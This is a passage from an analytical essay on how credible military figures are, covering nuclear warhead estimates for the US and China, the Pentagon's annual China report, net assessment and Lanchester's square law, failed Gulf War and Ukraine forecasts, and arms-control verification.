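|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, September 2009 | 5,200 | 5,113 | 87 too high |
| Stockpile, September 2020 | 3,800 | 3,750 | 50 too high |
| Stockpile, September 2023 | 3,708 | 3,748 | 40 too low |
| Retired warheads, September 2020 | 1,750 | About 2,000 | About 250 too low |
| Retired warheads, September 2023 | 1,336 | About 2,000 | About 660 too low |

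All three stockpile estimates were within 2 per cent of the official figures. The first is the most impressive, because the government had not previously published a current total, although it had announced the approximate size of its cuts. The Federation has since said its estimate was only 13 warheads off, but it apparently compared the official number with a different estimate. The two later tests were much easier. Repeating the official figure for 2020 would have missed the 2023 figure by two warheads, while the Federation's estimate missed it by 40.

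The estimates of retired warheads were much worse because the researchers had assumed the United States was still dismantling about 300 a year. It dismantled 184 in 2020 and only 69 in 2023. The current estimate of 1,342 retired warheads may be too low for the same reason. To reduce the number from about 2,000 to 1,342 by January 2026, the United States would have had to dismantle around 280 a year, about four times as many as in 2023.

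These tests provide little evidence about the accuracy of the estimates for China. The United States publishes budgets and detailed plans for its nuclear weapons, while China publishes almost nothing comparable. Nobody outside the Chinese government can check the estimate of 620 warheads against the true figure. Such tests may also become rarer. Britain said in 2021 that it would stop publishing figures for its operational stockpile, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would enlarge its arsenal and no longer disclose its size.

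### How independent the estimates are

SIPRI also gives 620 warheads for China in 2026, but this does not independently confirm the Federation's estimate. Kristensen and Korda, who lead the Federation's nuclear project, also wrote SIPRI's chapter. According to a footnote in the chapter, its tables summarise their work for the Federation.

The estimates also depend partly on American intelligence. The figure of 300 DF-26 launchers comes from the Pentagon, and the Notebook warns that it may include launchers for unfinished bases. The Notebook also estimates that China keeps about 34 warheads on missiles, partly because American officials said privately that submarines on patrol might be armed. An older SIPRI page says that its nuclear data come only from open sources, but SIPRI's fuller account of its methods also mentions private conversations with officials and occasional leaks, which readers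 cannot check.

The researchers do not always accept official claims, however. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda thought it was closer to 4,400. In June 2021, just before Eveleth's discovery, they doubted US forecasts that China would at least double its arsenal within a decade. They had good reason, because earlier forecasts had proved too high, but by their own figures China has since more than doubled its 2019 arsenal, as forecast.

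New START's expiry also makes outside analysts' work harder. They still assume that Russia's deployed forces are close to the last numbers reported under the treaty, and that assumption will become less reliable as the declarations age. Changes in their totals can also reflect reassessments rather than changes in the arsenal. Their estimate of the Russian stockpile rose from 4,309 to 4,400 between 2025 and 2026, largely because they reassessed how many warheads Russia assigns to shorter-range weapons.

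## The Pentagon's annual report on China

Many of the counts of Chinese missiles that outside researchers use come from a report that the US Department of Defense writes for Congress. Analysts usually call it the China Military Power Report. The department began the series in 2000, skipped 2001, and released the 25th edition in December 2025. The report is a unilateral assessment, and China has no right to correct it.

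### What the law requires

Congress ordered the report in its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000. The first edition, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Military Power of People's Republic of China* (2000), quotes the instruction to cover Chinese strategy and the "probable future course" of the country's military technology. The report must cover the next 20 years, so the department has to make forecasts as well as describe the present. Congress replaced "military power" in the title with the milder "military and security developments" in the act for fiscal 2010, which is quoted in the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2013). The law also requires a classified version.

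In 2025, the requirement was due to lapse on 31 January 2027, and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Finstad, 2025) proposed extending it to 2030. A Senate Armed Services Committee bill would extend it to 31 January 2032. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but the full Senate had not passed it by mid-October.

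Officials who work on China in the office of the Secretary of Defense prepare the report with the intelligence agencies. Michael Chase, one of those officials, said in CSIS's *A Discussion on the Defense Department's 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) that his staff try to refine every estimate each year, sometimes by changing the method. Readers see the new estimate but seldom learn what changed. For example, the department's estimate of how far China's military spending exceeds the official budget went from 30–40 per cent in 2023 to 40–90 per cent in 2024 and 32–63 per cent in 2025.

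Before publication, officials remove details that could reveal how the United States got its information. The report therefore often states a conclusion without the evidence for it, such as the claim that China has "likely" loaded more than 100 of its new missile silos. If the report follows the American intelligence agencies' standard scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. The public version also gives no margin of error for its warhead totals and no record of disagreements between agencies.

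Official review takes time, so the report is out of date when it appears. When the Department of Defense released the December 2024 edition, it described the report as mainly an assessment of 2023.

### Soviet Military Power and the Soviet reply

The format goes back to *Soviet Military Power*, a booklet that the Pentagon first published in September 1981. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that NATO ministers who had seen a secret briefing wanted a version they could show the public. The Pentagon published nine more editions by 1991. Because satellite photographs were secret, it used paintings of many Soviet weapons. One illustration laid the outline of a Soviet tank factory over the centre of Washington to show the factory's size. The first edition contained little about American forces, so readers could not compare its Soviet missile counts with American totals.

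The Soviet defence ministry replied in early 1982 with *Whence the Threat to Peace*, a booklet in much the same style about American forces. It relied heavily on figures the Americans had already published and argued that the two sides were roughly equal. It disclosed little about Soviet weapons, so readers could not use it to check the Pentagon's numbers.

Later evidence showed that some of the American claims were inflated. *Soviet Military Power* presented a site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, as a centre for laser weapons that might attack satellites. In 1989 a group of American politicians and scientists visited the site and found lasers far too weak for that. The booklet also gave the impression that the Soviet build-up was accelerating, although the CIA had concluded by 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's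 yearly estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces.

But the United States also underestimated some of the weapons the Soviet Union already had. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at about 45,000 nuclear warheads, some 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. In these examples, the exaggerated claims were about future weapons and the pace of growth, not counts of existing weapons.

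### The warhead forecasts

The forecasts in the China report have mostly erred in the other direction. The Pentagon first published a number for China's warheads in 2020.

| Edition | Warheads China had | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within ten years |
| November 2021 | No total given | Up to 700 by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| November 2022 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
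| October 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| December 2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| December 2025 | Low 600s | Over 1,000 by 2030 |

The 2020 forecast was correct but far too cautious. By the Pentagon's own figures, China roughly doubled its stockpile in about two years instead of ten. The Pentagon raised its forecasts in November 2021, a few months after outside researchers found the new silo fields.

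The forecast of 1,000 warheads by 2030 has stayed the same for five editions and is still plausible. If China had 620 warheads at the end of 2024, it would need to add about 63 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, considerably fewer than the roughly 100 a year that the earlier editions implied.

The department dropped its forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035 after a single edition and has not explained why. The forecast assumed that China would keep up its pace. Reaching 1,500 by the end of 2035 would take about 80 more warheads a year from the end of 2024, which is not much faster than the growth the Pentagon still expects up to 2030. As late as March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, testified that China was expected to at least triple its stockpile by 2035.

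The slowdown announced in 2025 rests on a small difference between warhead estimates. The 2024 edition counted over 600 warheads as of mid-2024, while the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says that the stockpile "remained in the low 600s through 2024". At the earlier pace, China would have had about 650 warheads by the end of 2024. If "low 600s" means 620, the shortfall is 30 warheads over six months, or about 5 per cent of the total. Production may well have slowed, but an error of that size in either count could produce the same shortfall.

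Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, thinks the slowdown is not real. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) points out that the Pentagon's report gives no warhead count for 2025 itself. He also notes that the Federation of American Scientists had assumed only about 30 loaded silos early in 2025, while the Pentagon reported more than 100 in December. He takes the difference as evidence of at least 70 new warheads.

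That inference is weak, because the two numbers come from different organisations using different evidence. The Pentagon may have known about missiles that the Federation's researchers could not see. China could also have put existing warheads on newly loaded missiles. Schneider also suggests that Chinese disinformation or "deep state" analysis explains the Pentagon's figure, but he offers no direct evidence of either. His claim that the department has underestimated China's nuclear growth before is better supported, because it did so in 2020.

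### A shorter and friendlier edition

The 2025 edition has 100 pages, down from 182 in 2024 and 212 in 2023 (Erickson 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). The department decided to concentrate on new information instead of repeating older assessments, so the report leaves out China's ballistic missile submarines and several of its land-based missiles. Korda attributes the omissions to a lack of new information, not to a change of view, and advises readers to use several years' editions together. The new format makes it harder to follow a figure over time, because a reader who finds no entry for a weapon cannot tell whether the old figure still stands.

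The tone also changed. At the launch of the 2024 edition, Assistant Secretary of Defense Ely Ratner called China the department's "pacing challenge", its main standard for judging American forces. The preface to the 2025 edition doesn't use the phrase, and says that relations with China are "stronger than they have been in many years" and that the United States does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted the departure from the language of recent editions.

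The friendlier tone is mostly confined to the preface. The summary on the next page says that China's "historic military buildup" has made the American homeland increasingly vulnerable, and that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. President Trump was seeking better relations with Beijing at the time, which probably explains the preface's tone. It is much harder to tell whether diplomacy also influenced what the department left out.

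The department had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. That was not unusually late, since it released the previous two on 18 and 23 December.

### China's objections and its own publications

The Chinese government protests every year that the report spreads the idea of a "China threat", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Sounding the Warning*. The foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that the 2025 edition distorted China's defence policy, sowed discord between China and other countries, and gave the United States a pretext for keeping its military supremacy. China also treats the chapters on Taiwan as interference in its internal affairs. It says that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires and will never use nuclear weapons first.

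Some of this criticism is reasonable. A report on one country's forces makes them look more threatening if it includes little about the forces they would face. Ratner made a related point himself when he said a foreign report on American military power would describe a country that had greatly strengthened its position in Asia. But China has never published a warhead total, so it can call the Pentagon's figure exaggerated without giving the correct number. Ratner said China explicitly refused when American officials asked to discuss the nuclear build-up.

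China has no regular equivalent of the Pentagon's report, but it has produced several partial counterparts. The government has issued defence white papers since the 1990s. They explain its policy and give some spending figures, but no count of missiles or warheads. The National Institute for South China Sea Studies, on the Chinese island of Hainan, published reports on the American military presence in the Asia-Pacific region in 2016 and 2020. A research group in Beijing, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, issues a yearly report on American military activity in that sea.

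The Beijing group relies largely on the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast to avoid collisions. Anyone with the same tracking data can repeat part of its count, which is not possible for the Pentagon's warhead totals. However, American crews can switch off their transmitters, and the count is weak evidence of how well the forces could fight. Like the Soviet booklet of 1982, these publications describe the other side's forces and disclose little about the publisher's own.

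### How far politics shapes the figures

The Pentagon writes the report and also asks Congress for money, and a stronger China helps its case. The Vietnamese research site Nghiên cứu Biển Đông suggests that the report may be meant to support a larger budget. This suspicion is sensible and fits parts of *Soviet Military Power*, but it does not fit the 2020 warhead forecast, which was too low, or the slowdown reported in 2025. An agency trying to frighten Congress would have had little reason to publish either.

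There is better evidence that diplomacy affects the report's timing and wording. The first edition was due on 1 February 2000 but came out on 22 June. In Taiwan Communiqué, a newsletter that campaigned for Taiwan, *China's military threat continues* (2000) attributed the delay to the White House's desire to avoid more trouble with Beijing. The newsletter had its own reasons to criticise the White House, but the conciliatory preface of 2025 suggests that such pressures are real. Congress gets a report nearly every year, but recent editions have come out anywhere between September and late December.

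The main argument for the report is that much of its information is beyond the reach of anyone else who might publish it. SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists have no spies and cannot intercept Chinese communications. The department disclosed in the 2025 edition that China plans to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, up from three, and that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024. Erickson says the carrier figure had appeared nowhere else, and Korda says the launches had received very little public reporting.

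A published forecast also makes it easier to check politicians' claims. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that China might reach nuclear parity within four or five years. President Trump had said much the same in October 2025. The Pentagon's forecast of over 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 does little to support this claim, because the United States has about 3,700 in its stockpile. China would need 77 per cent more than 1,000 warheads just to match the roughly 1,770 that the United States has deployed.

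### How outside researchers use it

Outside researchers compare the report with other sources. Erickson (2025) separates facts the Pentagon revealed for the first time from those it only confirmed. The confirmations can be useful too. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that some Chinese missile silos had faulty lids, and the Pentagon later confirmed this. Korda uses the report to match American names for missiles with Chinese ones, which helps researchers avoid counting one missile as two. The report confirmed, for instance, that the Pentagon's CSS-10 Mod 2 covers both the DF-31A and the DF-31AG.

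Researchers can also correct the report when its subject is visible in satellite images. The 2025 edition said that the first of two new reactors that could make plutonium for weapons was probably still being tested. Korda replied that recent images suggested it might already be running. He also found that the report's maps of missile bases dated from April 2024, more than 20 months before publication.

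Careful readers can disagree about what has changed between editions. Korda found that the Pentagon's count of launchers had risen by 50 each for intercontinental and intermediate-range missiles. Schneider compared the same edition with the previous year's and found an increase only for intermediate-range missiles. Both editions are public, so anyone can settle the dispute by comparing the two tables.

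Outsiders cannot correct the warhead total in this way, but they will be able to judge the forecast of nine aircraft carriers. Erickson calls the plan "a heavy lift", since China's third carrier took about ten years to build. A carrier under construction sits in a dry dock for years, so commercial satellite images should show well before 2035 whether China is on track to have nine.

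## Counting weapons versus assessing military capability

A correct count of Chinese aircraft carriers in 2035 would still not show whether China could win a battle at sea. The same problem arose in the 1980s, when many analysts of NATO and the Warsaw Pact used similar figures for tanks and divisions but disagreed about which side would win a war in Germany. Some accused others of *bean counting*, or comparing forces by adding up their troops and weapons. The alternative is *net assessment*, which compares how two forces would perform against each other, accounting for training, geography, doctrine and logistics.

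### From counts to scores

*The Military Balance*, the IISS's yearly list of each country's troops and weapons, is the standard source of plain counts. In a foreword reprinted by the American research institute NIPP (2024), the historian Hew Strachan says researchers have good reason to rely on the book, but he thinks it has encouraged generations of them to start from crude numbers.

In the 1970s the US Army began using weighted scores to adjust such counts for weapon quality. Its analysts gave each weapon an effectiveness index relative to a reference weapon of the same kind, so a tank better than the reference tank might get 1.3. They also gave each kind of weapon a weight. For every type in a force, they multiplied the number of weapons by the index and the weight, then added up the results. Dividing this total by the total for a standard American armoured division gave the force's size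 in *armoured division equivalents*. The method resembles SIPRI's trend-indicator value, but its weights came from officers' judgement of usefulness in battle rather than from production costs.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much can depend on the weights.

| | Division X | Division Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300, index 1.0 | 200, index 1.3 |
| Artillery pieces | 100, index 1.0 | 150, index 1.0 |
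| Score if tanks and artillery both have a weight of 100 | 40,000 | 41,000 |
| Score if artillery has a weight of only 60 | 36,000 | 35,000 |

If one division has more tanks and another has more artillery, which one is stronger depends on how many artillery pieces an officer thinks a tank is worth.

In Europe, the Warsaw Pact's lead looked smaller in weighted scores than in weapon counts. The political scientist John Mearsheimer put the lead at about 1.2 to 1 in armoured division equivalents before either side mobilised, while the IISS counted 2.4 Pact tanks for every NATO tank. The ratios differ partly because Mearsheimer's covered only central Europe.

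### The argument that NATO could hold

In 1982 Mearsheimer argued that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in central Europe. He relied on a rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength where it tries to break through.

With an overall lead of 1.2 to 1, the Warsaw Pact could still heavily outnumber NATO in a few places. NATO divided the front among eight army corps. If all eight were equally strong, the Pact's forces would be worth 9.6 of them. The Pact could put the equivalent of three corps against each of two NATO corps and still have 3.6 left to face the other six. Mearsheimer's case that NATO could hold therefore also depended on geography and time. Forests, hills and towns left few routes wide enough for massed armour, so many attacking divisions would have to wait behind others. NATO could use the delay to move reserves if it had mobilised promptly.

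Barry Posen, another political scientist, modelled an attempted Warsaw Pact breakthrough. A successful attack bends the front line and makes it longer, so both sides need more troops to hold it. Posen calculated whether NATO would run out of troops first. He also gave NATO credit for its heavy spending on supply, repair and communications, which a count of tanks or divisions leaves out. NATO held the line under the assumptions he thought reasonable, but not under assumptions more favourable to the Pact.

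Joshua Epstein, of the Brookings Institution, let the two sides in his model change their behaviour during the battle. Defenders could retreat when their losses became too high, and attackers could slow down to reduce theirs. He also concluded that NATO had the means to stop an attack, but he rejected Mearsheimer's three-to-one rule because he thought the record of past battles did not support it.

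Others were much less confident. In *An Unfavorable Situation*, Thomson (1988) complained that calling the balance "better than other people think" had no analytical content. British officials worried about an attack with little warning. In 1980 the defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the prime minister that a short war of this kind would suit the Soviet Union far better. Such a war would have given NATO little time to mobilise. Military Strategy Magazine later criticised Mearsheimer and most other analysts of the period for neglecting NATO's actual plans, doctrine and force structures. Congress ordered its own research agencies to assess the balance, in a study group chaired by the head of GAO.

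Eliot Cohen, a political scientist who was also sceptical of the optimists, replied in 1988 that their models presented guesses as precise numbers. A modeller had to assume how many tanks each side would lose per day, how fast an army would advance and when NATO's governments would agree to mobilise, because there had been no such war from which to measure these things. The models also left out much of Soviet strategy, including the use of surprise.

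Cohen was right that the results depended on guesses, but anyone who judges a military balance has to guess, and a published model at least lets readers change the guesses. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance* (1988) lists the variables and constants in its combat model and the values it used. Posen's two sets of assumptions were useful in the same way, because they showed what a reader had to believe about the Soviet army before trusting NATO's defences. No evidence could settle the argument because the war never happened.

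### Lanchester's square law

The simplest well-known model of combat shows both what such calculations can explain and how easily they go wrong. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published it during the First World War. Suppose that *A* and *B* are the numbers of weapons on each side, that each weapon in force A destroys enemy weapons at a rate *a*, and that each weapon in force B does so at a rate *b*. Each side then loses weapons in proportion to the number firing at it:

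d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle. The two sides are evenly matched when *aA*² = *bB*². If B has twice as many weapons as A, then *B*² is four times *A*², so each of A's weapons must be four times as effective as each of B's for the sides to be evenly matched.

This is because a larger force both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. With 1,000 tanks against 2,000, each tank on the smaller side faces the fire of two enemy tanks, while each tank on the larger side faces the fire of half a tank on average, so the smaller side's tanks are each under four times as much fire. The table shows the result if the two sides fought until one was destroyed.

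| Effectiveness of each tank in the smaller force, relative to an enemy tank | Winner | Tanks the winner has left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Larger force | 1,732 of 2,000 |
| 2 times | Larger force | 1,414 of 2,000 |
| 3 times | Larger force | 1,000 of 2,000 |
| 4 times | Neither | 0 |
| 5 times | Smaller force | 447 of 1,000 |

These results assume that every tank can fire at any enemy tank, and that crews switch to a new target as soon as they destroy the old one. They also assume that effectiveness never changes, that nobody retreats or surrenders, and that no reinforcements arrive. Most of these conditions don't hold in real battles.

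For example, if the larger force attacks in two waves of 1,000, and the second arrives only after the first has been destroyed, the smaller force's tanks need to be only twice as effective to break even. It would have 707 tanks left after the first wave, just enough to match the second. The required advantage also falls to two if crews fire blindly into an area, because a larger force then offers more targets. Whether the smaller side needs an advantage of two or four depends on roads, timing and visibility, which do not appear in a count of tanks. This is why Mearsheimer's narrow routes mattered so much to his argument. Epstein rejected Lanchester's equations altogether, partly because they do not account for a losing army withdrawing.

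### Net assessment in the Pentagon

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment made comparisons that went beyond counting weapons. Andrew Marshall became its first director in 1973 and ran it until January 2015. According to a Department of Defense list of officials (2026), the director's job was to compare the current standing, trends and prospects of American military capabilities with those of other countries, and to identify future threats and opportunities.

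Under Marshall, the office compared the two sides over decades in particular areas of competition, such as nuclear forces, navies and the armies in Europe. It studied how Soviet officers measured the balance, because a Soviet decision to attack would depend on Soviet calculations. It also asked what each side's choices cost the other. A new American bomber might be worth buying partly because the Soviet Union would spend heavily on air defences along its long borders, an effect that a count of each side's bombers would not show.

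The Office of Net Assessment's studies were mostly classified (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). An honest net assessment has to describe the weaknesses of one's own forces as well as the enemy's, so publishing it would help the enemy. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, credits the office with anticipating China's military challenge several decades early, but because the studies are secret, outsiders can't tell how many of its other warnings turned out to be wrong.

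On 13 March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment to close, reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts. The office had about a dozen employees and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Senator Charles Grassley had long criticised its contracts and called the office "wasteful and ineffective". Fox News (2025) reported that it had produced no classified net assessments for years. If so, it had stopped doing its main job. Yang (2025) argued in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the closure would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and raise the risk of miscalculation.

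Hegseth apparently restored the office in a reduced form, according to an October 2025 Washington Post report cited in the reference article *Office of Net Assessment*. The Pentagon's July 2026 list of officials still shows the office and the post of director as disestablished, with no successor. Both accounts could be correct if the new office has a lower-ranking head, since the list covers only senior positions.

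### The casualty forecasts of 1991

Some of the analysts from the NATO debate could test their methods against the Gulf War. Iraq had several thousand tanks and an army that many commentators called battle-hardened after eight years of war with Iran. Before the ground war, Epstein used his model to estimate that roughly 3,000 to 16,000 Americans would be killed or wounded. Some other forecasts ran to tens of thousands. In fact, 148 Americans died in action and 467 were wounded, so Epstein's range was about five to 26 times the actual total of 615.

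Mearsheimer came much closer. He predicted a quick victory with fewer than 1,000 American deaths, because he thought that Iraqi troops could not fight a mobile armoured battle and that American crews, equipment and air power were far better.

Part of the forecast's error came from a bad count. American commanders believed that Iraq had about 540,000 troops in and around Kuwait, while later studies suggested fewer than 350,000. Under the square law, that correction alone would reduce Iraq's strength by more than half, but it would not explain a forecast 26 times too high. American tank crews could see and hit Iraqi tanks at ranges where the Iraqis could not see them, and many Iraqi soldiers surrendered after weeks of bombing. Lanchester's equations leave out surrender, and nobody could have predicted from a list of Iraqi tanks how many crews would abandon them.

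### The forecasts of a quick Russian victory

In 2022 most experts made the opposite mistake and overestimated the attacker. Two weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly said that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Angus King said officials had told Congress that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Instead, Ukraine forced the Russians to retreat from Kyiv after a few weeks, and later drove them out of the city of Kherson and much of the Kharkiv region.

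In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), Eliot Cohen, who had criticised the NATO models in 1988, and the historian Phillips O'Brien examined 181 reports and articles to find out why analysts had erred. They found that 10 to 20 analysts dominated public discussion, cited one another and largely agreed. These analysts described a modern Russian army with sophisticated doctrine and recent combat experience in Syria, but said little about its supply system and almost nothing about corruption.

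In his foreword to the study, Strachan partly blames *The Military Balance*. He argues that equipment counts are so exact that they overshadow morale and will, which are also part of fighting power. Before the war, commentators often cited Russia's 900,000 active troops against Ukraine's 209,000, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. Under the square law, Ukrainian soldiers would have had to be more than 18 times as effective to match the Russian force.

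But most of those Russian soldiers were not going to invade. At the end of December 2021, the force on the border numbered about 175,000, fewer than Ukraine's active troops. With this figure, the same law gives Ukraine the advantage even if its soldiers were only as good as Russia's. Ukraine could not put all its troops in one place either, so neither calculation is a reliable forecast. Still, counting only the soldiers who would fight should have made analysts less confident. The Russians also had to cover a front of around 1,000 kilometres, and wet ground kept many of their vehicles on the roads, where they could not all fight at once.

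Analysts had also failed to count much of what Ukraine had. By 2019 Ukraine had doubled the number of its artillery battalions and had the second-largest artillery force in Europe, after Russia's. It had also bought thousands of anti-tank missiles.

The study's own evidence therefore does not support putting most of the blame on counting. Analysts tried to judge training, doctrine and experience, as net assessment requires, and misjudged them. They took choreographed exercises and bombing raids in Syria as evidence that Russia could coordinate a large invasion against an enemy that fought back.

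Some specialists defended their profession. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) accepted that Russia had performed much worse than most analysts expected, but stressed Moscow's political misjudgements and warned against sweeping conclusions about Russian military power. Cohen and O'Brien replied that poor logistics and exposed armoured columns would have hurt Russia under almost any plan, and that they had found no evidence that the general staff had objected.

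Wars are inherently hard to predict, as The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) points out, but that is a poor defence of analysts who gave forecasts in hours or days with few reservations. Their confidence also had consequences. In *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong*, Cohen and O'Brien argue that too much pessimism can be as harmful as too much optimism. Western governments hesitated to send advanced weapons partly because they expected Ukraine to lose before it could use them.

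### The case for counting

Counts are still useful despite these failures. Numbers mattered in every model in the NATO debate, and under the square law they matter more than quality. By NATO's count in 1988, the Pact had about three times as many tanks, so each NATO tank would have had to be nine times as effective as a Pact tank to offset the difference. The CFE Treaty's equal ceilings removed the need for any such advantage in tanks, and the two sides did not have to agree on whose crews were better.

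Counts also take little work to compile and are fairly easy to check. A researcher using open sources can list an army's tanks, and a rival researcher can point to a missing regiment. It is much harder to show that someone has overrated an army's morale by 20 per cent. Governments can still manipulate counts, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did in 1988 and 1989 by choosing different definitions of a tank, but others could find the difference and negotiate over it. Few readers will notice if an analyst slightly changes the assumed loss rate in a combat model to get a different result.

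Treaties need units that both sides can see, such as tanks, which an inspector can count in a depot. If the CFE Treaty had limited armoured division equivalents instead of tanks, 22 governments would have had to agree on how good each weapon was, which an inspector cannot observe. Each would have had a reason to underrate its own weapons, and proving the others wrong could have meant revealing secret test results.

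Governments could still make those judgements for themselves. The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of a CFE Treaty* (1990) used weighted scores to study how the proposed limits would change the balance of ground forces. Soviet analysts could apply other weights to the same limits, and the two sides could sign the treaty without agreeing on the results.

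## What made military numbers credible

Governments believed the CFE figures partly because inspectors could count tanks. But the fact that tanks are easy to count cannot be the whole explanation, because the two alliances had published very different tank totals in 1988 and 1989. The nine cases also differed in what a producer risked by giving a false figure.

| Case | Who produced the figure | What they counted | Who could check it | Cost of a false figure | After an error or an exit |
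|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT and the Vienna troop talks | The two sides, about themselves and each other | Missile launchers and bombers; troops | Each side by satellite for launchers; nobody for troops | Probable exposure for launchers; little for troops | Neither side proved its troop count, and the Vienna talks ended without a treaty |
| CFE Treaty | Each party | Five kinds of weapon, by unit and place | Foreign inspectors | Possible loss of the treaty | The Soviet Union agreed to extra cuts in 1991; Russia left in stages from 2007 |
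| Vienna Document | Each state | Units, troops, weapons and exercises | Foreign officers, on a few visits | Formal questions and a meeting | Russia refused to answer questions, then to send data; most others still report |
| UN arms register and spending reports | Governments that choose to report | Arms exports and imports; military budgets | Readers who compare entries | Almost none | China stayed away until 2007 |
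| SIPRI's estimate for China | An independent institute | Military spending | Readers of Chinese documents | Reputation | SIPRI found its own mistakes and lowered the total |
| SIPRI's trend-indicator value | An independent institute | Deliveries of major weapons | Readers, except for the choice of weights | Reputation, if anyone notices | SIPRI recalculates the series back to 1950 when its rules change |
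| Nuclear arsenals | Treaty members; outside researchers | Warheads and launchers | Inspectors until 2020; readers of the estimates | Exposure under the treaty; reputation for researchers | Russia stopped sending data in 2023, and the United States followed |
| The Pentagon's China report | One government, about a rival | Chinese forces, present and future | Few outsiders | Little, since the evidence is secret | The Pentagon raised one forecast and dropped another without explanation |
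| Weapon counts and assessments | Institutes and defence ministries | Weapons; fighting power | Readers for weapons; perhaps only a war for fighting power | Reputation, and bad decisions by those who relied on it | Analysts argued over why their 2022 forecasts had failed |

Nine cases are too few to isolate a single cause of credibility. The CFE Treaty combined agreed definitions, a reporting schedule and inspectors, so its record cannot show which mattered most. The cases can still provide counterexamples to a proposed cause.

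### Six possible causes

Countries find it hard to lie about large objects, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit battleships without inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote the British Admiralty's view that on numbers of ships and sizes of guns "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Warheads inside a missile are not visible from space, but New START's warhead figures were still credible because inspectors could count them up close.

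The parties to the CFE Treaty agreed on what counted as a tank before they exchanged data. The Vienna Document sets equally exact thresholds for military exercises, but an army can also use them to work out how small to keep each exercise to avoid observers.

A second source makes a number more credible if it is independent. Commercial satellite images and American intelligence both pointed to China's new silo fields. The same people produced SIPRI's and the Federation of American Scientists' figures of 620 Chinese warheads, so the match is not independent confirmation. Exporters and importers report separately to the UN register, but only a quarter of the comparable entries for 2017 matched, and nobody was responsible for finding out which government was right.

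SIPRI's figure for Chinese military construction was about 700 times too high. Its researchers could trace the cause because SIPRI had published its method, but the error had been publicly visible for years. Outside researchers use the Pentagon's count of Chinese missile launchers even though the Pentagon does not publish how it makes the count.

Fixed reporting dates help people compare figures for the same day. American officials probably misjudged the Soviet declaration of November 1990 partly because they compared it with older intelligence. But a deadline alone does little to make states report. The UN register has one every year, and only 43 states reported for 2018.

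The last possible cause of credibility is that the producer had no stake in the result. The Federation of American Scientists had no arsenal to hide, and its estimates of the American stockpile came within 2 per cent of the official counts. But the Soviet Union's 1990 declaration of its forces was closer to the truth than the American estimate, even though the Soviet Union had an obvious reason to understate them.

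The Soviet declaration suggests that a figure is credible if its producer would probably be caught lying and would lose something as a result. This seems to be a better explanation than any of the six alone. The Soviet Union had to list its tanks regiment by regiment, expected inspectors, and stood to lose legal limits on NATO's forces. A government that misreports to the UN register risks almost nothing. On this view, visible objects, clear definitions and second sources matter mainly because they make lies easier to detect. They do less to prevent honest mistakes, such as the forecasts that Kyiv would fall within days.

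Detecting a violation also has to have consequences. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The history of the CFE Treaty's flank limits supports this. Russia missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting them, and the other parties agreed to revise them in 1996. But in the 1991 dispute, before the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union gave way when President Bush held up ratification.

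### The trade-off between openness and security

If inspections make figures credible, rivals might seem to have every reason to allow them. Coe and Vaynman built a model to explain why they seldom do. In it, state B promises not to arm, and state A watches for cheating. An attempt to arm costs B an amount *k* and succeeds within one period with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, B has no reason to cheat secretly if

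[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

*S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most that A can offer B for keeping its promise. B loses this reward if A detects a failed attempt to build new weapons, or if the attempt succeeds, because new weapons soon become known. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under A's punishment.

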